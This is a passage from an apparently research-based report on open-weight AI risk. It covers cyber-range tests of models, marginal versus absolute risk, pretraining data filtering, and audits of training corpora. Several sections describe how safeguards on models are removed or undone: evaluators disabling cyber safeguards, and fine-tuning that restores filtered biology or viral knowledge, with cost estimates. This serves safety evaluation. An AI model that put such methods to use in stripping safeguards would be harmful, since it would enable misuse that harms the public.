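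The company then compared the released model with a similar version trained without the removal. Both had to write working attacks on recently disclosed flaws in real software, with up to three attempts at each. The version without the removal succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks and the released model on 81.0%, so the removal doubled the failure rate. Maier notes that the released model was still considerably better at writing such attacks than Kimi K3.

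AISI published its own results on December 8, in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Mythos 5 is a closed model that Anthropic released in June 2026. AISI tested both models on three new cyber ranges with stronger defences than The Last Ones. Most of the results in the table come from Faisal's *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (2026).

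| Cyber range | Starting point and defences | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing Life | Inside a small company network with antivirus on every machine | 3 of 10 attempts completed | 2 of 10 completed |
| Doing Life Advanced | Outside the network, with patched machines and one vulnerable website | 1 of 10 completed | None completed; best attempt reached step 21 of 23 |
| Zero Energy | A more secure network with no planted route in | None of 12 completed | None of 12 completed |

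In each of the first two rows, the models differ by only one completed attempt, which doesn't show that either is better. A stronger model could pass the hardest test. AISI reports in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that these two closed OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards turned off, completed it in every finished run.

AISI ran Kimi K3.1 Pro as released, through an online interface, and turned off the safeguards on Mythos 5. Kimi refused none of the tasks. Each attempt was limited to 200 million tokens, and each successful run cost about $42. If failed attempts cost about the same, one completed attack on the Doing Life network would cost around $140 on average. For gpt-oss, OpenAI had assumed an attacker with at least a million dollars, but this attack needed no fine-tuning.

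### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

AISI expresses the difference between open and closed models as a time lag. It finds the closed model that performs about as well as the best open one and counts the months between their releases. In July 2026 it put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for open models released between January and September 2025, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

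The figure of four to seven months comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On cyber ranges, it matched only Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI treats the second comparison as weaker evidence because it used few ranges. AISI also couldn't tell whether models stalled because they lacked hacking skill or because they were bad at sustaining a long plan.

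Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared about four and a half months after Mythos 5, so AISI concluded that the gap had broadly held. The research group Epoch AI estimates the gap at six to seven months, with GLM-5.3 as the best open model (Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The two estimates use different tests and different open models, so a difference of a month or two between them means little.

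Open-weight models can become much more dangerous even if their lag behind closed models stays the same. In July, the best open-weight model AISI had tested completed an attack on a weakly defended network in one of ten attempts. By December, an open-weight model could complete an attack on a network with antivirus and other basic protections in three of ten attempts. If closed models improve faster and the lag stays the same, each new open model will bring a larger jump in ability.

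The true lag may also be shorter than the published one. In July, AISI did not fine-tune the open models or otherwise tailor its methods to them, and it says it probably slightly underestimated their maximum capability. An attacker who put more work into an open model might match a more recent closed one.

### Absolute and marginal risk

OpenAI and Moonshot both justified their releases partly by comparing their models with ones that already existed. Such comparisons address marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds beyond that from other available models and tools. Absolute risk is the total risk of harm from a model. A capable model can have high absolute risk but almost no marginal risk if an equally capable one is already available.

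The argument for a marginal standard is that withholding a model prevents little harm if attackers can simply download another. The main objection is that the available models change with every release. If R₀ is the risk from the open models available today and Rₙ is the risk after n more releases, then

marginal risk of release n = Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁

and adding up the marginal risks of all n releases gives Rₙ − R₀, the entire rise. A rule that limits each release to an increase of d therefore allows a total increase of n × d.

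Suppose developers agree not to release a model that scores more than five points above the best open model on a test of dangerous ability, and the best open model scores 20%. Ten successive releases could each add four points, following the rule every time, and raise the top score to 60%. Measurement error makes the problem worse. Some of OpenAI's margins of error were several points wide, so evaluators could report each four-point step as no clear difference.

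OpenAI raises this objection itself and recommends also considering absolute risk, so that a series of small steps doesn't bring open models to a dangerous level. A fixed limit would prevent this only if other developers observed it too. A company that stopped at the limit while its competitors continued would lose users and prevent little harm. OpenAI expects that even small open models may reach its "High" level if progress continues at a similar pace. It suggests developing ways to stop people from training models for harmful tasks and making society more resilient to attacks.

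According to Maier, Moonshot replies that capability should spread gradually and that open access also helps defenders, for example by letting them check old software that rarely gets a security review. On this view, small steps help because they give defenders time to adapt. AISI similarly describes the lag between closed and open models as time to prepare. This argument depends on how much defenders do in those few months, which none of these evaluations measured.

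Another disagreement is over which existing models should count. Moonshot said it aimed not to release weights that "would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). By this standard, an open release is acceptable if a closed model is already more capable. Moonshot said Kimi K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months, and AISI's later comparison with Mythos 5 fits that claim.

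A closed model doesn't give attackers the same access as an equally capable open-weight model, because its developer still controls how people use it. Releasing the open-weight model adds a great deal of risk if those controls work, but much less if attackers can easily get around them. For its comparison, OpenAI assumed that attackers can, and used the version of o3 that does not refuse as an upper estimate of what they could already get from a closed model. The marginal risk of an open release therefore depends partly on how well closed models' safeguards work, which testing the open model alone can't measure.

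### How common adversarial fine-tuning tests are

In their 2026 review, Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it with adversarial fine-tuning before release. They consider such tests necessary for judging the risk from open weights, and note that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards.

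The evaluations of later models don't add a clear second example. The table compares how each team tried to bring out the models' abilities and whether refusals interfered.

| Evaluation | Elicitation | Effect of refusals |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, biology (OpenAI) | Reinforcement learning and a web browser | Reduced one score to 0.0 before fine-tuning |
| gpt-oss-120b, cybersecurity (OpenAI) | Reinforcement learning, a browser and a terminal | None |
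| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, cybersecurity (AISI) | Up to five attempts at each short task, with no specific elicitation | DeepSeek refused occasionally, but usable runs followed |
| Kimi K3, cybersecurity (UK AISI and CAISI) | Long runs with a token limit, with no reported fine-tuning | None |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, cybersecurity (AISI) | Long runs with a token limit, using the model as released | None |

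Moonshot's own test of Kimi K3.1 Pro comes closest to an audit of retained capabilities. Before publishing the weights, Moonshot measured a dangerous ability, and it reported the results with and without a safeguard. The safeguard lowered the released model's score by 9.5 points, but the published accounts describe no attempt to raise it again. Moonshot could have fine-tuned the released model on security exercises and measured how much training it took to regain those points.

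Amazon's December 1, 2026 announcement of its open-weight model Ergo concentrates on performance. It reports results in coding, science and professional work, and ranks Ergo first among US open-weight models on all seven of its coding benchmarks (Amazon, 2026). The announcement doesn't show whether Amazon tested for dangerous capabilities, because developers often publish safety tests separately. OpenAI, for instance, put its full safety evaluations of gpt-oss in a separate model card.

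Governments now test open-weight models fairly regularly, at least for cybersecurity capabilities. Before Kimi K3, CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released in November 2025, and found that the model improved only modestly on DeepSeek V3.1 across cybersecurity, software engineering, science and mathematics. Government institutes compare models from several developers, which a company testing its own release may have little reason to do.

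Testing models as released has worked in cybersecurity because the models rarely refuse. The same approach could fail badly in biology, as gpt-oss's score of 0.0 shows. The 2026 government evaluations described here covered only cybersecurity, and AISI warns against generalizing its results to other capabilities.

Limited resources and time are two obstacles to wider testing. OpenAI said it lacked the capacity to fine-tune every model in its comparison. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than 20 times as many as gpt-oss-120b, so fine-tuning it would need far more hardware. The institutes published their assessment of Kimi K3 a week after its launch, which left little time for a long training run even if they'd had the weights.

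### How results change after release

Each of these scores applies to a particular date, set of tools and budget, and can quickly become outdated. In July, the institutes found Kimi K3 well behind the leading closed models in cybersecurity. About three months later, Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which performed about as well as the best closed model of June. It is the same base model with much more training on top, according to Moonshot's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*.

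Kimi K3 was also an open-weight model, so other people could train it in the same way, and they would have no reason to remove the security exercises. Moonshot's unrestricted version, which succeeded on 90.5% of the attack tasks, therefore roughly indicates what a very well-resourced outsider could achieve with Kimi K3. Most outsiders would achieve less, because few have Moonshot's data, computing power or experience. Still, trimming the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro did not limit what people could build from the weights already published.

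Extra training does not always help this much. OpenAI's cybersecurity training barely changed gpt-oss, which OpenAI attributed to the large amount of reinforcement learning the model had already received. Moonshot spent far more on further training and covered hundreds of kinds of task, but the two cases also involve different models and tests, so it isn't clear how much of the difference came from the budget.

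Better tools can raise scores without any change to the weights. OpenAI noted that other researchers had improved results by having a model delegate parts of a task to helpers, which its own simple setup did not allow. AISI's token limits also end attempts that might have succeeded if allowed to continue. The published scores may therefore understate what a patient attacker could achieve.

The simulated networks err in the other direction, overstating how well models would do against real targets. The networks had no active defenders, and models were not penalized for setting off alerts. The Last Ones and both versions of Doing Life also contained a planted route to the target. A model that completes one of them might fail against a real company with the same software and a competent security team. Since nobody has measured the size of either error, these results are better for comparing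 models tested in the same way than for predicting how often real attacks would succeed.

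## Pretraining experiments that leave out dangerous text

Researchers use relearning and elicitation tests to try to find out what a finished model knows. They can also train two models from scratch in the same way but leave certain text out of one model's data. Comparing the two gives the strongest kind of evidence that a model's training composition (the sources, proportions and filters behind its data) affects what it can do, because the missing text is the only planned difference between them. A gap in biology scores between two companies' models could have many causes, since those models also differ in size, design and length of training.

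Matched pairs also provide reference models, which most audits lack. An auditor can apply unlearning to the unfiltered model and compare the result with the filtered model.

Filters miss some documents, so the filtered model may still know a little about the dangerous subject. Comparing against it would then underestimate how much capability the safety-trained model retains. Pretraining is also expensive, and teams often train each version only once, so a small difference between the two may be due to chance.

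### The Deep Ignorance filter

For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues pretrained several models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. The first 500 billion tokens were general web text, and the last 50 billion included more specialised and instructional material.

Their filter has two stages. For the first, another language model compiled a list of keywords from 24,453 documents on subjects related to WMDP's biology questions. Documents with fewer than two of these keywords, 91.58% of the pretraining documents, went straight into the training data. In the second, a small classifier trained on about 198,000 labelled documents judged whether each remaining document was really about the unwanted subjects. Running the classifier took an estimated 0.83% of the computing power used to train the model.

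The strong filter skips the classifier and removes every document the keywords flag, which was 8.42% of pretraining documents and 9.36% of those in the final phase. The weak filter treats the pretraining documents the same way but uses the classifier in the final phase, where it removed only 4.96%. The classifier therefore cleared nearly half of the flagged documents in that phase, so the strong filter probably discards a good deal of harmless science. O'Brien and colleagues chose to remove too much rather than too little. To keep the amount of training equal, they trained the filtered models on some of the remaining text twice.

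The amount of knowledge the filter appears to remove depends on the scoring method. The filtered models scored no better than chance when each answer was scored without showing them the other options. On the robust set of multiple-choice questions, the strongest filter lowered the score by 8.5 points, only about half the drop needed to reach chance. Scores for general knowledge and common sense did not decline overall.

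Anthropic ran a similar experiment, filtering out text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) report that the filtering preserved useful abilities and reduced above-chance accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by 33%. On a four-option test, for example, where chance is 25%, a model that would have scored 40% would score 35%.

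### Fine-tuning and open-book tests

Low scores could still mean that the filtered models retained the knowledge but didn't use it in their answers. In the most informative check on this, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia text unrelated to biological threats. An unfiltered model that they had treated with circuit breaking quickly regained its biology score, while the filtered models' scores didn't change. The unfiltered model had therefore retained its knowledge despite the circuit breaking, and the result suggests that the filtered models had none to recover.

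The team then fine-tuned the models on two passes through the same 24,453 documents that had supplied the keywords, which took about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as those with safeguards added after pretraining. They were also the most resistant to the team's other forms of tampering, except for an attack that raised their multiple-choice scores by altering their activations. The same attack failed when the models couldn't see the answer options, so it may have taught them to exploit clues in the options.

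The developers ran these tests themselves, and the published curves show the average of four fine-tuning runs, not the most successful one. Still, the attacks were much longer than those that had defeated earlier safeguards.

Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The closed-book version of the test gave a model only the question, while the open-book version also gave it the abstract, which contained the answer. The filtered models did well on the open-book version, so they could read and reason about the subject even though they had not learned its facts.

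Unlike filtering, circuit breaking interfered with answering even when the abstract was supplied. Combining the two methods made up for the weaknesses of each, but no model held up when the team both fine-tuned it and supplied the abstracts.

An auditor should test a filtered model both with and without a search tool. The score without search is evidence about the weights, and the score with search is closer to the help a user could get. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the relevant passage can also read it without a model, so the model may add little. That argument is weaker for a novice who needs several papers explained and combined.

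The team also tried replacing the missing knowledge with false information by adding incorrect rewrites of the biology documents to the final phase of training. This barely slowed later fine-tuning, and it often raised the models' biology scores. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that even false text about biology made the models better at exploiting clues in the test.

### Why halving the biology data may have failed

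OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss seems to point the other way. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* reports that the company roughly halved several biology datasets in gpt-oss's pretraining data. It hadn't done this for o4-mini, a closed model with similar scores on general science and mathematics tests. OpenAI therefore expected o4-mini, once trained not to refuse, to do better than gpt-oss in biology. Instead, gpt-oss did about as well as its general ability would predict.

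Casper and colleagues count this as a case where filtering was ineffective. But it is much weaker evidence than a matched pair, because the two models may differ in size, design and later training, and any of these could have hidden the effect of the missing biology. OpenAI also reused an older filter to remove harmful weapons-related text from gpt-oss's data. The comparison was about the halving, so it doesn't show whether that filter worked.

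Randomly discarding half of the biology documents might do little because copies of most facts would remain. If ten documents in the training data state a certain fact, an average of five would survive, and the chance that all ten disappear is 1 in 1,024. A topic filter that catches 95% of such documents would remove all ten about 60% of the time. A model can often learn a fact from a few repetitions, so random halving leaves most facts learnable, while the filter makes many of them unavailable. This calculation treats documents as independent, which real ones are not, but the difference would remain large.

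OpenAI also concluded that an attacker might not gain much by giving gpt-oss more biology text, since having half as much had made no visible difference. That is plausible for general biology, because the model had already been trained on a great deal of it. But the result is little evidence about a narrow subject that a filter had removed almost completely, where the first few documents would matter most. OpenAI did not test either case.

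### Filtering individual words

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, studied how the effect of filtering changes with model size and filter precision. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and tried to remove medical knowledge, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while keeping knowledge of biology.

A document filter has to keep or discard a whole page. Rathi and Radford also built a filter that works on individual tokens, so it can hide two medical sentences in a news article and keep the rest. Even short fragments can teach a model, as when GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some basic French from short quotations in otherwise English pages.

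They measured the effect as a compute slowdown:

slowdown = computing power used to train the filtered model / computing power an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well

For the largest models, hiding medical tokens caused a slowdown of more than 7,000-fold, compared with about 30-fold for removing documents. The filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew, because unfiltered models improved at medicine faster than filtered ones.

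The figure of 7,000 is probably less exact than it looks. By the usual rule for how computing power grows with model size, the largest model in the main series used only about 900 times as much as the smallest. The estimate therefore seems to depend on extending a trend line beyond the trained models.

Even when the slowdown is large, the missing knowledge may not take much training to restore. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned the 1.8-billion-parameter models on medical papers until they predicted such text as well as the unfiltered model did. Undoing token filtering took 13 times as many tokens as undoing RMU, the unlearning method described earlier, while undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as many. O'Brien and colleagues had found a much larger advantage for document filtering, but they tested question answering, used a larger model and compared filtering with different safeguards.

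When Rathi and Radford deliberately mislabelled a small extra share of tokens, filtering became much less effective, and further mistakes had a diminishing effect. This supports the explanation for gpt-oss, because a little leftover text restores much of the ability. They could partly compensate for a poor classifier by setting it to remove more text, but this somewhat weakened the model's other abilities.

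In one test, hiding medical tokens during pretraining made it easier to teach models to refuse medical questions, even though filtering could leave them knowing less about what to refuse. After the same refusal training, these models refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary requests. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Token filtering and refusal training may therefore work well together, although refusals offer little protection once someone has the weights.

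### Protein models from 8 million to 3 billion parameters

The most thorough test of filtering across model sizes used protein sequences, which are strings of letters that stand for amino acids, rather than text. Developers usually release protein language models with open weights, and biologists use them to predict how a mutation will affect a protein. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. They trained every model on about 315 billion tokens.

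Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at predicting viral sequences but barely affected their predictions for other proteins. In a separate test, the models ranked mutations by their likely effect, and the researchers calculated the correlation between each ranking and laboratory measurements, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. From the smallest model size to the largest, the correlation on viral proteins rose by 0.196 for the unfiltered model but by only 0.071, or 36% as much, for the filtered one. On non-viral proteins, both improved by almost exactly the same amount.

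The loss in performance varied widely between virus families. Retroviruses, which the unfiltered models predicted best, accounted for most of it, while several other families showed almost no decline on the mutation test. Filtering can only remove ability that a model would otherwise have had, so it has little effect on families that the unfiltered model predicts poorly. An auditor who reported only the average loss would overstate the filter's effect on most of the viruses it covers.

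Removing more data helped, but with diminishing returns. The narrowest filter removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, about 0.11% of the database. The broadest removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, about 4.8%. At 650 million parameters, the broadest filter had 1.6 times the effect of the narrowest on viral sequence prediction, though it removed roughly 42 times as many entries.

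Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored almost all of the lost performance. The most expensive case, a model with 3 billion parameters, took 12 to 20 hours on a single H100 graphics processor (GPU), which costs $47 to $79 at $4 an hour. The recovered models became slightly worse on other proteins. Recovery cost more as models grew, which suggests that it could become an obstacle for much larger models. However, the team tested only five sizes, with one training run for each version.

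A further test shows why a reference model needs the same treatment as the model under audit. Fine-tuning the largest filtered model on laboratory results for non-viral proteins raised its correlation on viral ones from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of its gap with the original unfiltered model. But the same fine-tuning also improved the unfiltered model, and the filtered one still trailed it by 0.091. Comparing the fine-tuned filtered model only with the original unfiltered one could therefore make the filter seem easier to undo with harmless data than it was.

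### The genome model Evo 2

Evo 2 is an open-weight model trained on DNA. Its developers left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants, out of the training data. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this kept the seven-billion-parameter version from having capabilities involving those viruses.

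Fine-tuning the model on related viruses for 50 steps took less than an hour on one H100. The model then predicted the sequences of a closely related species missing from the fine-tuning data about as well as it predicted harmless DNA. Across more distant groups, 1,000 steps improved predictions modestly in one case, and 2,000 steps did not improve them significantly in another. Maiwald and colleagues likewise found that filtering out some viral families had little effect on the model's ability with others. Both results suggest that a model needs data on a virus or its near relatives to predict it well.

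Fine-tuning also raised Evo 2's correlation on the mutation test from 0.034 to 0.164, close to the level of a protein model trained without a filter. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* cites a second test with a similar result. In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) partly restored the capability with sequences from 110 viruses that infect humans.

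Wei and colleagues make the stronger claim that some of the knowledge was in Evo 2 before any fine-tuning. They trained probes to predict the effects of mutations from the model's activations and reached a correlation of 0.159, about the same as after fine-tuning. They report that Evo 2 did 52.8% better on this task than Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with no special training on DNA, which puts Llama's correlation at about 0.10. Much of the probes' success therefore doesn't depend on a genome model, and may come from the labelled mutations used to train the probes.

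The rest could still be real knowledge of biology rather than a leak in the filter. Viruses use the same genetic code and build proteins from the same amino acids as the organisms they infect, so a model could learn something useful about viruses from DNA that the filter was right to keep. Wei and colleagues had no unfiltered Evo 2 to compare against, so nobody can tell how much the filter removed or how much of the fine-tuned performance was new. Maiwald and colleagues make the same criticism of Black and colleagues' test, and they trained matched models partly for that reason.

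None of these scores is high enough to make Evo 2 a dependable tool for causing harm. Scale AI, one of the organisations behind the first study, calls the model's predictions too modest and unreliable for that.

### Suppressing knowledge during pretraining

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) tested whether training a model against a subject, in addition to filtering out text about it, makes knowledge of it harder to restore. Like Rathi and Radford, Glarou and Jaggi used medicine as the unwanted subject. They trained models from 113 million to about 1 billion parameters. A classifier ranked the training documents by medical content, and the researchers removed the top 20%, measured in tokens. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction (gradient ascent) on the most medical of the removed documents, which made those documents less likely under the model.

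They then counted how many tokens of medical papers each model needed to match an unfiltered model of the same size at predicting such text. The table shows the results in millions of tokens.

| Model size | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | Document filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
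| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

At the largest size, suppression multiplied the required fine-tuning by about 20 and had very little effect on general text. It made the model somewhat worse at biology, but so did filtering alone. The benefit grew with size, but the researchers changed some settings for the largest models, so the last row isn't strictly comparable with the others.

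The advantage was smaller when the models answered medical questions. By the end of a longer fine-tuning run, the suppressed models did no worse on these questions than models trained with token filtering. They had still needed far more data to adapt to the text of medical papers, though adapting to that text is not quite the same as learning medicine.

Glarou and Jaggi leave open why suppression works. The model may start with less medical knowledge, or its internal organisation may make medicine harder to learn. The second possibility would matter to an auditor because a reference model that learns unusually slowly would gain too little from fine-tuning, making the audited model seem to have retained more than it did. A model trained only on filtered data is therefore the safer reference.

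### What it costs to restore filtered knowledge

Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that undoing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost under $100. O'Brien and colleagues needed about 17 hours on two H200 processors for their four fine-tuning runs, so one full run takes close to 10 processor-hours, or $50 at $5 an hour. The table compares this estimate with the other experiments.

| Experiment | What the fine-tuning aimed to restore | Time on one GPU | Cost |
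|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues, 6.9 billion parameters | Answers to biology questions | About 10 hours | About $50 |
| Maiwald and colleagues, 3 billion | Prediction of viral proteins | 12 to 20 hours | $47 to $79 |
| Wei and colleagues, 7 billion | Prediction of viral mutations | 29 hours | About $116 |
| Glarou and Jaggi, 1 billion, with suppression | Prediction of medical papers | About 40 seconds | About 4 cents |

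The cost in the third row assumes $4 an hour. The last row is a rough conversion from the published number of tokens, using the hardware efficiency that Maiwald and colleagues assumed. None of the rows includes failed attempts, staff or data.

The first row gives the cost of the longest fine-tuning attack that O'Brien and colleagues ran. They say their models resisted it, but Maiwald and colleagues read the same experiment as showing that recovery takes up to 10,000 steps. If full recovery takes longer, it would cost more, but even ten times as much training would cost only about $500.

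The claim of tamper resistance is relative to earlier safeguards, and lasting for thousands of steps is a large improvement over them. But each step costs about half a cent, so the extra steps add little expense. O'Brien and colleagues accept this, noting that anyone who can run 100 steps could almost certainly run many more.

They give more weight to the cost of data. Based on what WMDP cost to build, they suggest that collecting good fine-tuning material could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help. The $100 estimate assumes someone already has such a dataset. O'Brien and colleagues had one because other researchers had made it. A person seeking real weapons knowledge would have to find or write the material, and nobody has measured how good it would need to be. If the attacker could look the material up, fine-tuning might not be necessary, given the open-book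 result.

Filtering training data offers much less protection for protein and genome models, because most of the relevant sequences are in public databases. The main remaining obstacle to misuse is technical skill. GovAI concludes that filtering slows or deters people who want to misuse these models but doesn't block them.

Maiwald and colleagues restored their filtered models' performance by training them on the proteins the filter had removed, so most of the recovered performance was probably newly taught. Cheap recovery therefore doesn't show that a filter left the knowledge in place. In audit terms, the filtered model has little retained capability, which means the filter worked as intended. But its elicited score is high even on a budget of $80, so the filter would not stop a moderately skilled person who had the data.

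### Larger models and other subjects

All the matched models here are small by current standards. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters as the *Deep Ignorance* models, and Reflection trained Beam on more than 40 times as many tokens. Filtering became more effective as models got larger in both the medical and the protein experiments. But Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a very capable model might learn a dangerous subject from the few documents a filter misses. Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need more extensive filtering.

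The tests also measure practical ability only indirectly. A model that predicts the text of a medical paper well, for example, may be unable to treat a patient. The *Deep Ignorance* models had no training as assistants, and the team tested them on single questions, so the results don't show how filtering affects a model that plans and carries out a project.

Filtering may work best for facts. A particular virology result appears in a limited number of documents, and a model that never reads them is unlikely to guess it. Hostility and a willingness to help with crimes don't depend on precise knowledge, and ordinary text is full of traces of them. O'Brien and colleagues hypothesize that this explains why other researchers who filtered out toxic text sometimes got models that were easier to manipulate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also finds that filtering seems to work better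 on broad areas of knowledge than on narrower behaviours.

Cybersecurity is harder to filter out than biology, because attackers and defenders need many of the same skills and both rely on ordinary programming. The closest large-scale example is Kimi K3.1 Pro, which kept most of its hacking ability after Moonshot trimmed the training data. Moonshot started from an existing base model and kept general programming tasks, so a stricter filter applied from the beginning might have removed more of that ability. It would probably also have made the model worse at writing and repairing software.

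General reasoning poses a similar problem, since no set of documents contains it. A model that reasons well could infer some missing facts from harmless ones or, as in the open-book test, make good use of whatever information it finds. Casper and colleagues ask whether dangerous capabilities can emerge from filtered data, and how much of that data would be needed. Answering this would require matched models that can make such inferences, and the ones trained so far are probably too weak.

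## Direct searches of web-scale training data

Most auditors have one finished model and can't afford to pretrain a second for comparison. If the developer shares the training data, auditors can search it directly for dangerous text. Searching before training is better because, as Casper and colleagues note, developers may discover a faulty filter only at the end of a long training run, when fixing it could mean starting again.

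An auditor who has all of a model's training documents can count how many came from each website, search for particular phrases, run a classifier over every document, or read a random sample. Much of the text usually comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit that archives web pages. According to *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* (Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy, 2025), Common Crawl supplied more than 80% of the tokens for some models, including OpenAI's GPT-3.

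### How an index makes trillions of tokens searchable

Scanning trillions of tokens afresh for every search would take far too long, so search tools build an index first. Infini-gram, which Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, introduced, uses a suffix array. This is a list of every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. Khan and Pandey (2026), in *Cascade*, illustrate the idea with the word "banana":

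| Place in the list | Text from this position onwards | Position in the word |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | 6 |
| 2 | ana | 4 |
| 3 | anana | 2 |
| 4 | banana | 1 |
| 5 | na | 5 |
| 6 | nana | 3 |

To find "ana", the program checks the middle of the list, works out which half to keep, and repeats. The two entries that begin with "ana" are next to each other, in places 2 and 3, so the program can count them by finding only the first and last. Halving a list of 1.4 trillion positions about 40 times leaves a single entry, so even an enormous corpus takes little time to search.

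The infini-gram index needs seven bytes per token, two for the token and five for its entry in the sorted list. Liu and colleagues indexed four public corpora totaling 5 trillion tokens. Indexing one of them, RedPajama, which has 1.4 trillion tokens, took about two days on a single server with 128 processors. Counting a phrase's occurrences with the finished index takes under 20 milliseconds on average. *OLMoTrace* (2025), a tool that matches a model's answers to its training documents, runs on an infini-gram index.

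Later tools are smaller or faster. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) indexed 46 terabytes of web text with a compressed index 44% as large as the text. Compression slows searches, which can take up to 25 seconds for a 1,000-character passage. Khan and Pandey's method used a graphics processor to index 198 billion tokens in 23 minutes.

At infini-gram's original speed, indexing a corpus as large as Beam's 23.8 trillion tokens would take one server about 34 days and fill 167 terabytes of disk, which a developer could easily afford. The obstacle for outside auditors is that few strong models have open training data, and even fewer have open training data that is indexed (Ruckdeschel, Bogers and Rogers, 2026, *InfiniSearch*).

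An auditor could use an index of the training data to check a developer's filter. Suppose the filter should have removed 1,000 known papers. The auditor picks a distinctive sentence from each paper and searches the index for it. If 40 of the sentences turn up, the filter missed at least 4% of the papers. The true figure could be higher, because a translated or badly scanned copy would not match.

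### What an exact search misses

A search for "heart attack" won't find a paper that only uses the term "myocardial infarction". Ruckdeschel and colleagues built InfiniSearch to reduce this problem. The tool uses a language model to generate related terms and searches for those too.

The test used 301 questions about a large collection of web pages, with an average of 228 relevant pages per question. The main terms in the questions matched 69.6% of the relevant pages. Adding terms suggested by Claude Opus 4.6 raised this to 85.0%, but the average for the hardest tenth of the questions was only 45.4%. The relevance labels came from another language model, so these percentages are approximate.

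The wider search also matched about 3.8 million pages per question, and roughly one in 20,000 of them was relevant. InfiniSearch therefore narrows the search and ranks the remaining pages. The 1,000 highest-ranked pages contained 39% of the relevant ones. That may be enough for someone who wants a few good examples, but an auditor who wants to show that a subject is absent needs the other 61%.

### Audits before 2025

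*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) gave one of the first detailed accounts of a web-scale dataset, C4. C4 is a filtered version of Common Crawl's April 2019 snapshot, with 156 billion tokens in 365 million documents. Its largest single source was, unexpectedly, Google's patent website. More than a tenth of the patents came from countries whose patent offices require filings in a language other than English, so machine translation probably produced many of the English versions.

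C4 also contained 33.9 million tokens from US military websites, about 0.02% of the total. Counts like these can reveal unexpected technical material, but they don't establish whether it is dangerous, since a page on a military website could be a weapons manual or a press release.

Dodge and colleagues also examined what the filters had removed. One filter deleted every page containing any word from a list of obscenities, and it disproportionately removed text by and about minorities. The deleted pages averaged about 1,400 tokens, compared with 430 for the remaining pages, based on the published totals. This is presumably because a long page has more chances to include a listed word. A keyword filter for weapons-related text might likewise catch long scientific papers more often than short posts on the same subject.

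In *Quality at a Glance* (Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues, 2021), 51 volunteers checked 205 language-specific text collections, reading up to 100 random lines from each. Fifteen samples contained no correct text in the expected language, and many collections had wrong or ambiguous language labels. In mC4, the multilingual counterpart of C4, the volunteers judged 93% of the text acceptable when languages with more text counted for more, but only 72% when every language counted equally. An auditor who uses these labels to choose a classifier for each language will sometimes choose the wrong one, especially for languages with little text.

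Elazar and colleagues examined several corpora in *What's In My Big Data?* (2023). According to *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025), they documented the websites the text came from, test questions that had leaked into it, and personal information. Xu and colleagues put the indexed text at 35 terabytes. The index allowed only exact matches. Ruckdeschel and colleagues report that indexes from this period are no longer public or must be self-hosted. The old searches are therefore hard to repeat.

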